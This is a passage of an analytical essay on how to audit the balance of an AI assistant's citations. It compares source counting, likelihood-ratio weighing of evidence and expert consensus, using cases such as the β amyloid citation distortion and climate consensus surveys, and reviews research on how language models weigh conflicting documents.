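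An auditor could define the pool of available sources as the 1,047 hits, the 573 relevant papers, or the final 50. Comparing the report with the final 50 tests only how the tool wrote it. Comparing it with the 573 also tests how the tool chose the 50, a step that Tay, a librarian, couldn't inspect. Neither comparison covers papers that the 20 queries missed. The pool also isn't quite stable, since repeated searches a few minutes apart gave slightly different rankings, although the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly.

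Changing the wording of a question can also change the pool of papers. Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1* (2026), a guide to the tool, gives two sample questions about caffeine. The first is whether it improves memory, and the second is how it compares with prescription drugs for older adults with mild dementia. Papers that answer the first question may contain little about the second, so an auditor who builds the pool from the first could wrongly fault an answer to the second.

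Even a search that finds every published paper can give a skewed count, because journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. Tay points out that if 80% of the papers answer "yes", that share may partly reflect what researchers managed to publish.

### Two hundred and forty-two papers on one claim

Even a complete pool can mislead when its sources copy from one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is produced in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the claim in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The 242 papers were linked by 675 citations about the claim, of which 636 supported it,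 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

Few of the papers contained any relevant data. Greenberg compared ten that did. Four had data that supported the claim, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

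The critical data were not obviously weak. Three of the six papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, in samples that typically contain thousands. Two more of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. Its researchers never again cited one of these two, although they cited other papers with data on β amyloid 104 times, so rivalry between laboratories can't explain the whole pattern.

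Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted 220,553 citation chains supporting it, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold. Other researchers ignored the critical data rather than publishing rebuttals.

Authors also expressed some ideas with more certainty as they repeated them. One was that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears. Several papers stated this as fact and cited earlier papers that had offered it only as a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations on this point, nine were to papers that didn't mention timing. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals and found selective citation or invented support in eight.

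Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did no experiments on whether it was true, but the case shows how badly a count can mislead. At least 200 articles had presented the claim as likely or established. Suppose an auditor takes the 242 papers as the pool and treats 200 of them, or 83%, as supportive. An assistant that cites the ten papers with data will have four citations for the claim and six against. At a rate of 83%, the probability of four or fewer supportive citations out of ten is 0.003, so the auditor flags the answer for leaning too far against the claim. If the assistant instead cites ten reviews that repeat the claim, the probability of all ten being supportive is 0.15, and the answer passes.

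Nobody had to plan this outcome, though someone who deliberately flooded the pool with copies could produce it too.

### Honest studies, wrong majority

Counting can give the wrong answer even when every source in the pool is an independent, honest study with its own data. The statisticians Hedges and Olkin examined this problem in 1980, when research reviewers usually counted how many studies had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one larger than chance alone would often produce. If a large proportion had, the reviewers concluded that the effect was real. Critics call this method vote counting.

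Small studies often miss real effects. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. If every study of a real effect has a power of 0.3, about 70% of them will report no significant effect. The formula for randomly drawn citations, with p set to 0.3, also gives the probability that more than half of the studies detect the effect. It is 4.7% for ten studies, 1.7% for 20 and about 0.1% for 50. As the number of studies grows, the share that detect the effect gets closer to 30%, so it becomes more likely that most studies will miss it. Viechtbauer (2016), in lecture slides that credit Hedges and Olkin, gives the general result that when power is low, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows without limit.

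The same ten studies can support the opposite conclusion if someone asks how likely their results are. Suppose three detect the effect and seven don't, and that a study would report an effect 5% of the time if there were none. The odds in favour of a real effect, for a reader who started at 1 to 1, are

(0.3/0.05)³ × (0.7/0.95)⁷ = 216 × 0.118, or about 25 to 1.

That is a 96% probability that the effect exists, even though seven of the ten studies were negative. Each positive study multiplies the odds by six, while each negative one lowers them by only about a quarter, because negative results are common whether or not the effect exists. If an assistant cited seven negative studies and three positive ones to match the count, most readers would probably conclude that the effect is doubtful.

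Counting votes can make studies seem to disagree even when their findings are similar. The textbook chapter *Why vote-counting is bad* describes three studies with similar estimates of an effect. Only the largest is precise enough for its result to be statistically significant, so a reviewer who counts votes would call the evidence inconsistent, with one study for the effect and two against it.

Counting is safer if it uses only the direction of each result. Under the usual assumption that estimates follow a bell curve, about 87% of the studies in the example would point the right way, even though only 30% reach significance. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call counting by significance "unacceptable" but accept counting by direction when reviewers lack the data for anything better. Their chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, is part of the Cochrane Handbook, a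 manual for reviews of medical evidence. A count of directions still ignores how large each effect is and how many people each study included.

*Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis* (Bushman and Wang, 2009) defends more sophisticated ways of counting, but only for studies that don't report enough to estimate the size of the effect. When studies do report enough, reviewers should estimate the effect sizes and combine them.

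Specialists still count votes despite these warnings. *Synthesis methods other than meta-analysis were commonly used but seldom specified* (Cumpston, Brennan and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 reviews of public health and health systems research published in 2018. Sixty combined at least some results without a meta-analysis, the standard method of pooling effect sizes, and 54 of those 60 counted votes. At least 36 counted by significance, and only three clearly counted by direction. An auditor who labels papers by their stated conclusions will often count by significance too, since researchers tend to report a non-significant result as a failure to find an effect.

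### Tools that tally papers

Some literature tools now do this counting for the reader. For a yes/no question, Consensus displays a meter with the percentages of papers under "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no". Tay describes the meter as essentially vote counting. It counts a study of 50 people the same as a study of 5,000, and a tiny effect the same as a large one.

One of Tay's examples is the question of whether chess training improves children's academic performance. According to SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, the meter counted seven studies as yes, two as possibly, four as mixed and four as no. The percentages alone therefore favour chess. But none of the seven was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and the more negative conclusions clustered among these stronger designs. Consensus shows such details beside the meter, so a careful reader can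 notice the pattern. Tay considers the meter a reasonable way to start a conversation about the literature, but a poor substitute for a meta-analysis.

Little research on the Consensus app was published in its first years. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research*, a review of the app, reports a December 2024 search of 210 databases, only four of which returned relevant results.

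A related tool, scite, finds the sentence in which one paper cites another and classifies the citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) tested it more directly, on systematic reviews that had cited retracted pharmacy papers. Of 313 citations to papers in scite's database, the tool had classified only 98. It lacked the full text for most of the rest, or had no record of the citation. The researchers then classified those 98 themselves.

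| Classified by | Supporting | Mentioning | Contrasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scite | 2 | 96 | 0 |
| Bakker and colleagues | 42 | 39 | 17 |

Without neutral citations, scite's labels give a split of 100% to 0% (based on two citations), and the researchers' labels give 71% to 29%.

Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, objected that the test had used the wrong definitions. All four work for the company that owns scite and hold shares in it. They say scite labels a citation supporting or contrasting only if the citing authors offer evidence for or against the earlier work, so they would treat a sentence that calls the paper linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited" as a mention. Bakker and colleagues had counted a citation as supporting if the review used the retracted paper in its results without noting the retraction or seriously criticising the research.

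In *Authors' Reply to Rife et al*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025) defended their definition as suited to systematic reviews, where including a study in the results is itself a judgement that it is sound. They also wrote that most citations in their study were mentions, but their own count was 39 out of 98.

Citations of retracted papers are unusual, so the test can't show how accurate scite is in general. The disagreement over definitions is the more serious problem for an audit. Both definitions are reasonable, but an auditor who used scite's would treat a dismissive remark about a discredited paper as neutral and leave it out of the count.

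### Repairing the count

A defender of the count can answer that these faults come from the pool of sources, which the auditor should clean before counting. The first step is to remove duplicates. Software can easily match identical pages, but recognizing a rewritten press release or a second paper on the same patients takes closer reading. Greenberg could say only that two of the supportive papers "probably" shared most of their data.

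A more thorough fix is to group pages by the study they rest on and count each study once. This would have helped with β amyloid, where most papers had no data of their own. But Greenberg notes that while software could identify the most influential papers, finding those with relevant data required careful reading. Strict grouping would also remove systematic reviews because they contain no new data, although a good one may be the best source an assistant could cite. A single study can also report several outcomes that point in different directions. McKenzie and Brennan insist that only one outcome per study should be counted, so someone has to choose which one.

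These choices can decide whether an answer passes. Suppose an answer about β amyloid has seven citations for the claim and three against. If the pool is all 242 papers, 83% are in favour, the probability of seven or fewer supportive citations is 0.24, and the answer passes. If the pool is the ten papers with data, 40% are in favour, the probability of seven or more is 0.055, and the answer just passes. If the auditor merges the two papers that probably share data, three of the nine remaining studies are in favour, the probability falls to 0.020, and the answer fails.

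The auditor could also filter the pool by reliability, which requires an open judgement of quality or a stand-in for one. Consensus uses citation counts, study design and journal reputation, among others. Filtering by citation counts would have made the β amyloid pool worse, since they favour the four supportive papers over the six critical ones. Filtering by study design would have improved the chess count, but a language model assigns the design labels, and, as Tay points out, a reader can know that a study is a randomised trial without knowing whether the researchers ran it properly. Journal reputation is also an imperfect guide, because good journals publish some weak papers.

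Each repair therefore makes the count less attractive, because the auditor has to judge the evidence and two auditors who clean the same pool may end up with different splits. Reviewers of medical research have the same difficulty with meta-analyses. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, acknowledge that the process requires many judgements, and advise reviewers to repeat the analysis with different choices to see whether the findings hold. An auditor can recount the pool in the same way. If the verdict changes, as it does for the seven-to-three answer, the auditor has to argue for one way of treating the evidence over another.

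## Weighing the evidence

An auditor who has to judge the studies in a pool anyway could assess how strongly they favour each side instead of counting them. Under this second reference, an assistant's citations should reflect the weight of evidence. A large, careful trial would count for more than a small, careless one, and a reprinted press release would count for nothing.

### Likelihood ratios as weights

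The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the phrase an exact meaning. Take the probability of seeing the evidence E if claim A is true, divide it by the probability of seeing E if the rival claim B is true, and take the logarithm of this likelihood ratio:

weight of E for A = 10 × log₁₀ [P(E if A is true) / P(E if B is true)].

The factor of 10 gives the result in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing named while he and Good were breaking codes in the Second World War. One deciban corresponds to a ratio of about 5 to 4, which Good considered roughly the smallest weight a person can perceive. Negative weights favour B, and evidence equally likely under A and B has zero weight.

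The logarithm allows the weights of independent items to be added. A reader's starting log-odds plus the total weight give the log-odds the reader should end with. One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so it adds about 3 decibans for loading. Any other number is four-fifths as likely, so it subtracts about 1. One six and three other numbers therefore leave the odds almost unchanged, even though three of the four throws count against loading.

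In the earlier example of six studies for A and two for B, each study has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim it supports, or 4.8 decibans. A's studies total 28.6 decibans and B's total 9.5. The difference of 19.1 decibans corresponds to odds of 81 to 1 for A, or a probability of 98.8%.

The definition also explains why duplicate reports add no evidence. Once a reader knows about a study, a second article reporting it is equally likely whichever claim is true.

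### How reviewers approximate the weights

Reviewers of medical research seldom calculate likelihood ratios. When they pool studies in a meta-analysis, they usually weight each one by its precision, 1/s², where s is the standard error of its estimate. HealthKnowledge's *Interpreting meta-analyses* explains that they do this because the variance s² indicates how much information a trial contributes.

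Suppose claim A is that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points and claim B is that it does nothing. A large trial estimates a drop of 3 points with a standard error of 1. Two small trials each estimate a drop of 1 point with a standard error of 2. The large trial gets a weight of 1 and the small ones get 1/4 each, so the pooled estimate is (3 + 0.25 + 0.25)/1.5, or 2.3 points.

These weights are never negative, so they can't be weights of evidence in Good's sense, but the two are closely related. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of a trial's likelihood ratio is

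(1/s²) × d × (y − d/2),

where y is the trial's estimate and d is the effect that A predicts, here 4. Precision determines how far a trial moves the odds, and its result determines the direction. The large trial contributes 4 and the small ones −1 each. The total of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1 for A, or 88%, even though two of the three trials point to B.

However, a precise study can still be biased. Cochrane distinguishes imprecision, which scatters repeated studies around the right answer, from bias, which makes them wrong on average. Meta-analytic weights reflect only imprecision, so a huge trial dominates the average even if its design is bad. A likelihood ratio would take the design into account. If a trial was so badly run that it would have shown a benefit whether or not the drug worked, its ratio is close to 1, however large the trial. Reviewers approximate this by rating each study's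 risk of bias separately. For example, they check how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported every outcome they had planned to measure.

The last step is to grade the whole body of evidence, most often with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty, and reviewers lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, indirect relevance or signs of unpublished studies. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests AI agents on 65 questions from new Cochrane reviews, matches wording to each level. High certainty allows a plain statement, moderate calls for "probably", low for "may", and very low for "very uncertain". Even in these careful reviews, only 12 of the 65 questions had high-certainty evidence, while 29 had low or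 very low certainty.

A GRADE level can't be converted into the number of citations each side should get. It describes how sure the reviewers are of an estimate, whichever side the estimate favours, so they can be highly certain that a treatment makes no difference. The four levels also don't correspond to percentages.

### Share of the weight or degree of belief

An auditor with a likelihood ratio for every study still has to decide what the citations should match. In the six-against-two example, A has 28.6 of the 38.2 decibans, or 75% of the total weight, but the correct belief in A is 98.8%. A standard described as "the weight of evidence" could mean either figure.

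The share and the belief differ because the share depends on the ratio between the two sides' weights, while the belief depends on the difference between them. The same share is therefore compatible with almost any belief above 50%.

| Studies for A and B | Likelihood ratio of each study | A's share of the weight | Correct belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 1.1 | 75% | 59.4% |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 75% | 90.0% |
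| 6 and 2 | 3 | 75% | 98.8% |
| 12 and 4 | 3 | 75% | 99.98% |

Matching the share makes the citations look like the record, which is an advantage. But when the studies are equally strong, matching the share is the same as counting studies. An auditor who uses it expects the same citations for a nearly open question (the first row) as for a practically closed one (the last row).

Matching citations to the belief is worse, because it would allow B only about one citation in 82. An assistant that cited all eight studies and nothing else would fail, since at a rate of 98.8% for A, the probability of two or more citations for B among eight is 0.004. An audit should not penalise a list for being complete.

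A third aim is to cite whatever leaves the reader with the correct belief. This aim is better stated in terms of the weight of evidence, because readers start with different beliefs. Evidence that should take a reader from even odds to 98.8% confidence in A should take a reader who began at odds of 1 to 9 for A to 9 to 1, or 90%. The answer can move both readers by the right amount, which is 19.1 decibans.

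Good calls a summary sufficient if it has the same weight as the full evidence for every pair of hypotheses under consideration. He suggests sufficiency as an interpretation of the oath to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth, but only an approximate one, since "Anyone who swears to tell the whole truth has already committed perjury." If the eight studies are equally strong, the sentence "six of eight studies favour A" is sufficient. By weight alone, a list of four studies for A and none for B is also sufficient, as is a list of five and one or six and two, because each has four more studies for A than for B.

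The list with nothing for B leaves its reader unprepared for the other side's case, so the aim should also require the answer to include the strongest evidence on the losing side. Weaker evidence would not prepare the reader as well. Suppose B's two studies have likelihood ratios of 6 and 1.5, whose product is still 9. If an assistant cites four studies for A and B's weaker one, the reader is 98.2% sure of A, which is almost exactly right, but coming across the stronger study lowers that to 90%. If it cites five studies for A and B's stronger one, the reader starts at 97.6%, and coming across the weaker study lowers that only to 96.4%.

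Of the three aims, this one comes closest to preventing both selective omission and false balance, but it is also the hardest to audit. There is no single percentage to test statistically, and the auditor has to read the text as well as the list of citations, because one sentence about the record can convey as much as many citations. The auditor also has to predict how readers will combine what they see, and Koehler's participants misjudged expert agreement even with the full count in front of them.

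### Does the auditor need to know the answer already?

All three versions can be accused of being circular. On this objection, the audit is unnecessary if the auditor can weigh the evidence, because they already know the answer and don't need an assistant, and impossible if they can't, because they have nothing to compare the assistant's evidence against.

The first step, from weighing the evidence to knowing the answer, is nearly right for factual questions. The weight gives an answer only when someone combines it with starting odds, and a decision also depends on the stakes. But an auditor who knows that the evidence favours A by 19 decibans knows most of what a reader wanted to find out.

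An audit may be necessary even if the auditors can already answer the questions, because they test the assistant on behalf of other people. A few dozen questions with known answers could show how an assistant handles the millions that nobody checks, provided that the two kinds of question are similar.

Gumus had four AI agents search the medical literature and scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. When the agents could find the review, they averaged between 0.84 and 0.90. When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews and blocked anything published after the reviewers' search, the averages fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the drop came from agents running out of messages before answering, but the answers they did submit still averaged only 0.56 to 0.64. An assistant can therefore do well on questions where an auditor can check its answers against a published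 review, but much worse on questions that no one has reviewed.

The remaining premise is that an auditor who can't weigh the evidence has no reference to judge an answer against. The usual reply is that weighing evidence roughly is easier than answering the question. An auditor may not know whether the chance of A is 95% or 99%, but can still see that an answer presenting the question as a toss-up is wrong.

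Good's remarks on judgement support this only in part. He thought jurors would find it easier to judge a likelihood ratio than the two tiny probabilities that make it up. But he also thought that judging the final odds directly might often be easier than calculating them from starting odds and a ratio, because the starting odds are hard to define. He advised splitting the evidence into pieces, making both kinds of judgement and checking that they agree.

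A coarse weighting can settle more for some records than for others. Suppose the auditor can say only that each study's likelihood ratio is between 2 and 5. Belief in A is lowest if A's studies each get a ratio of 2 and B's each get 5, and highest if those values are swapped.

| Studies for A and B | Lowest belief in A | Highest belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 6 and 2 | 71.9% | over 99.9% |
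| 5 and 3 | 20.4% | 99.7% |
| 4 and 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

With six studies against two, A is ahead under any weights in that range, but with five against three the auditor can't tell which side is ahead. So the reply works for catching false balance on lopsided questions but fails on close ones, where leaving out the weaker side does the most harm. It also fails when a decision depends on a small difference. The patient considering the drug could not have learned from a coarse grade whether the risk of serious harm was 1.2% or 0.14%.

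A coarse standard can also be too easy to meet. Gumus accepted a statement of GRADE certainty if it was within one level of the review's, and with the reviews available, agents failed this test in only 2% to 4% of attempts. But an agent that always answered "moderate" would have passed on 55 of the 65 questions, or 85%. Agents most often failed the finer test of whether their wording suited the exact level, in 19% to 33% of attempts. The wording was too strong in 78% of those failures.

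Even a coarse weighting also requires judging whether sources are independent, which is difficult. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows that no method can always work out from the text alone which documents share an origin, since two sets of documents can have identical wording but draw their information from different sources.

### Models as weighers

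Checking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors will want a model to weigh the evidence. Assistants also have to weigh the documents they retrieve. Researchers have tested this ability mainly by giving models documents that disagree.

In an early test, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on contested questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed models two paragraphs with opposite answers and recorded which one the model followed. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing, while adding a prefix stating that the text was about the question made it clearly more convincing. The result for references is a weaker criticism of the models than it seems, because pasting references into a paragraph doesn't add to the evidence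 behind it. Following a paragraph because of the prefix is a clear error, since the prefix provides no evidence for the answer.

Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, but later models have a related tendency to be swayed by repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer in 63.7% of cases when the documents were distinct and in 75.6% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models also changed their answers more often when given paraphrases. By Good's definition, the paraphrases add nothing. The effect was weaker when the model had already been given one document on each side, which is some reason to give an assistant opposing evidence before it writes.

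Even the way evidence is divided into documents affects a model's answer. Liu and colleagues gave four small models 160 words from one source, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting the text raised the supported answer's probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging words from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A publisher who spreads one report over several pages could gain influence in the same way.

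Models do give some weight to who makes a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users when two sources conflicted. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced this repetition effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences, so the fault is at least partly correctable. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports the same fault in groups of models, which gave extra weight to facts that many members appeared to have stated, whether or not those members had separate sources.

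In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 divisive historical, political and religious questions, first without arguments and then after three to seven short arguments for one view. Agreement with that view never fell and usually rose. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to answer yes or no, it agreed with the argued view on four questions without the arguments and on 18 after reading them in one paragraph. Across the models, though, most answers stayed negative or neutral.

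A model isn't necessarily making a mistake when it shifts towards the only arguments it is given, and many of these questions depend on values, so there is no correct size of shift to compare the results with. Arguments borrowed from other questions were less persuasive, so the content of the arguments mattered to some extent. Other results look less like weighing evidence. Adding more arguments didn't consistently increase the effect, and when the same arguments appeared as a conversation in which gpt-oss-120b had supposedly agreed with each one, it said yes to only five questions instead of 18.

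Medicine allows a stricter test, because a model's conclusions can be compared with reviewers' published judgments of the same evidence. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the results. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. It matched them on 92% of questions when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's conclusion, and on 41% when none did. This last case can happen when several studies report firm conclusions but reviewers judge them too weak to settle the question. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove the problem.

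Models also do badly at grading the evidence for a claim without seeing its studies. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on clinical claims and found that their stated evidence grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did better, but it relied mostly on the wording of the claims and didn't transfer to other grading systems.

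Finding a good review helps much more. In Gumus's tests, 2.3% of answers failed when the agent had read the relevant Cochrane review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved the review. The agents were good at reporting the conclusions of people who had already weighed the evidence.

Writing the evidence down may help where no review exists. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine open models about 64 tosses of a coin, then showed them new tosses to see how firmly they held their estimates. An ideal reasoner would give the first 64 tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whatever the format. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they saw a list of outcomes, and 9 to 151 when they saw totals. When the models first wrote out the counts themselves, the weight was 58 to 67 in both formats. Naphade found almost no benefit from step-by-step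 reasoning, but asked for it only after the model had given an answer. A model could similarly list the separate studies and their strengths before it draws a conclusion. Errors in the list would carry into the conclusion, however, just as models in the coin study followed a written count that was wrong.

### When honest experts weigh differently

People who grade evidence professionally also disagree. In *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, an overview of reviews on swallowing problems after a stroke, two reviewers independently gave GRADE ratings to 162 results and chose the same level for 111 (68.5%). Since nearly all the final ratings were low or very low, two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would have agreed about 49% of the time.

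Agreement on risk of bias can be even lower. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compares ratings of the same trials by the original review authors, a new panel and the model ChatGPT-o3. Median agreement across types of bias was 0.28 between the two human groups and 0.33 between the model and the panel, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor who used a human expert instead of the model would not necessarily get a more reproducible reference standard.

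Some of these disagreements are about judgements that the data can't settle. In the case of the three blood pressure trials, one statistician assumes that the drug has the same true effect everywhere and gets 88% for A. Another expects the true effect to vary between populations, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and so uses a random-effects model, which adds that variance to each trial's own. This reduces the large trial's share of the weight from 67% to 44% and lowers the pooled estimate to 1.9 points. The second statistician therefore gives a 45% probability that the drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points on average, as opposed to not at all. They agree on every number in the trials but favour different claims, and three trials are too few to show which assumption is right.

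Judgements of quality have similar effects. Suppose one reviewer accepts all eight studies in the other example, gives A 75% of the weight and is 98.8% sure of A. A second thinks four of A's six studies have serious flaws and lowers their likelihood ratios from 3 to 1.5, which reduces A's share of the weight to 63% and the reviewer's confidence in A to 83.5%. A third disregards those four studies, so both figures fall to 50%. An answer with nine citations for A and one for B passes the test if we use either of the first two reviewers' weights, but fails if we use the third's.

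Reviewers normally settle such differences by discussion and publish only the agreed rating. An auditor who uses that rating as the reference can't see how close the decision was. In the acupuncture overview, reviewers initially disagreed on 51 of the 162 published grades.

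## Deferring to expert consensus

An auditor without specialist training has no good way to choose between two trained reviewers who grade the same evidence differently, but can still find out what most specialists in the field have concluded. Under this third reference, citations should reflect what the relevant experts believe, so if 97% of them accept a claim, about 97% of the citations that take a side should support it. Weighing the evidence on a drug takes statistical skill and a lot of reading, but a survey may be enough to find out whether the people who have done it agree. Some encyclopaedias and broadcasters appeal to consensus in their written policies for the same practical reason.

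### Why agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is also evidence about the claim, provided they are competent and judge independently. Suppose each expert answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. One expert's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and independent verdicts combine in the same way as independent studies. If eight experts out of ten favour A, a reader who started at even odds should reach odds of 1.5^6, or about 11 to 1. This is a probability of 92%, although each expert is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The French mathematician Condorcet published a version of this result in 1785. With 97 experts against three, the same calculation gives odds above 10^16 to 1, which is more certainty than any opinion survey can justify.

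The faulty assumption is that the experts judged independently. Experts in a field read the same journals and often learned from the same people. If the 97 had all taken their view from one colleague, and the three dissenters had each checked for themselves, there would be one independent judgement for A and three for B. The odds on A would be 0.44 to 1, so the minority would probably be right. Real fields fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and the percentage of experts who agree doesn't show how independent their judgements are.

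### Measuring agreement on climate change

Several teams have measured scientific agreement on climate change, and their figures depend on the method. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011. Two raters judged each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. Of the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% called the cause uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The well-known 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

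The same ratings give 33% agreement if the denominator is every abstract, and 99% if agreement only means not rejecting the claim. Cook and colleagues set aside abstracts that took no position because researchers seldom restate what their field takes for granted. They also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Where the abstract took no position, authors rated 53.8% of the papers as endorsing the consensus. Among all self-rated papers that took a position, 97% again endorsed it, although only 14% of the authors they contacted replied.

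The raters were volunteers who accepted the consensus themselves, and pairs of them initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticises the study for not testing for systematic differences between raters and not explaining how it kept them independent. Scientists who rated their own papers leaned further towards endorsement than the volunteers who rated the same papers, which eases the worry about bias.

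Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated Cook's study with papers from 2012 to 2020. They added the search term "climate change", without "global", and found that Cook's terms would have missed most of the sceptical papers. They drew 3,000 of the 88,125 results at random and removed 282 that weren't about climate science. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. Agreement is 99.53% if papers that state no position are excluded and 99.85% if they are counted as agreeing.

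Lynas and colleagues prefer the second figure because they think researchers who doubted the human role in climate change would be unlikely to publish repeated studies of its impacts without raising the question of its cause. Deciding whether an abstract implicitly endorses a claim is also more subjective than spotting a clear rejection.

On less prominent questions, a lack of published criticism is weak evidence that a claim is settled. About 97% of the citations Greenberg traced for the β amyloid claim were not critical, whether or not neutral citations are counted. The comparison with Cook's figure is rough because Cook counted papers rather than citations, but it shows that a literature can look almost unanimous even when its data are divided.

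Abstracts also rarely say explicitly that humans are the main cause of recent warming. Only 19 of the 2,718 in the Lynas sample did, and one explicitly put the human share below half. Most of the other endorsements were implied or gave no share.

Researchers can ask experts about the strong claim directly. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists and found that between 91% and 100% agreed that humans are causing warming, and that agreement generally rose with expertise. Of 153 independently confirmed climate experts, all but two (98.7%) said that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity. All of those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019 agreed. According to Monash Lens (2021), a 2009 survey had found 80% agreement among Earth scientists as a whole and more among climate specialists.

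All of these recent measures show that climate scientists overwhelmingly accept that humans are warming the planet. An audit that uses the percentage of experts who agree as a target for citations is still sensitive to small differences between the measures. Suppose an answer has ten citations, one of which opposes the consensus. If a fraction p of experts agree and each citation is drawn independently at that rate, the probability of at least one opposing citation is 1 − p^10.

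| Source of the reference | Agreement | Probability of at least one opposing citation in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues, lowest group | 91% | 0.61: passes |
| Cook and colleagues, abstracts with a position | 97.1% | 0.25: passes |
| Myers and colleagues, confirmed climate experts | 98.7% | 0.12: passes |
| Lynas and colleagues, silent papers dropped | 99.53% | 0.046: fails |
| Lynas and colleagues, silence as agreement | 99.85% | 0.015: fails |
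| Myers and colleagues, most published experts | 100% | 0: fails |

Under the last row, an answer could not cite any opposing source, even to explain what is wrong with it. Matching citations to the share of experts who agree can penalise an answer for being complete, just as matching them to the correct belief can.

The consensus works better as a standard for what an answer says. An auditor can check whether the answer reports that nearly all climate scientists accept the human role in climate change, however many sources it cites. Cheon used consensus in roughly this way, scoring how firmly models asserted it. Cheon chose climate change as the main test because its documented consensus offered "an unusually clean ground truth", and kept questions that depend on values out of the main results.

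### Polling scientists on one statement

Few fields have been surveyed as often as climate science. Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, points out in *Could it be aliens* (2026) that journalists usually quote a handful of experts, whose views may not be typical. Vickers has been building a network that can poll scientists quickly.

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Usually someone at the scientist's own institution sends a short email linking to a single statement, and the scientist picks one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In June 2023 the team contacted 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 6,807 replied, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with 25% for the survey by Myers and colleagues.

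The trial statement was that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19, and 93.2% of respondents agreed. That seems low for such a well-established claim. Lack of expertise doesn't explain this, because physicists agreed at about the same rate (93.5%) as everyone else. Some scientists may object to calling anything in science beyond doubt, and others may have chosen "neutral" to avoid giving an opinion.

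Wording mattered. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed with the original statement. The team asked again, using a Spanish statement that scientific evidence shows Covid-19 is caused by a virus, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The new wording, perhaps with some change in who replied, raised agreement by 21 percentage points.

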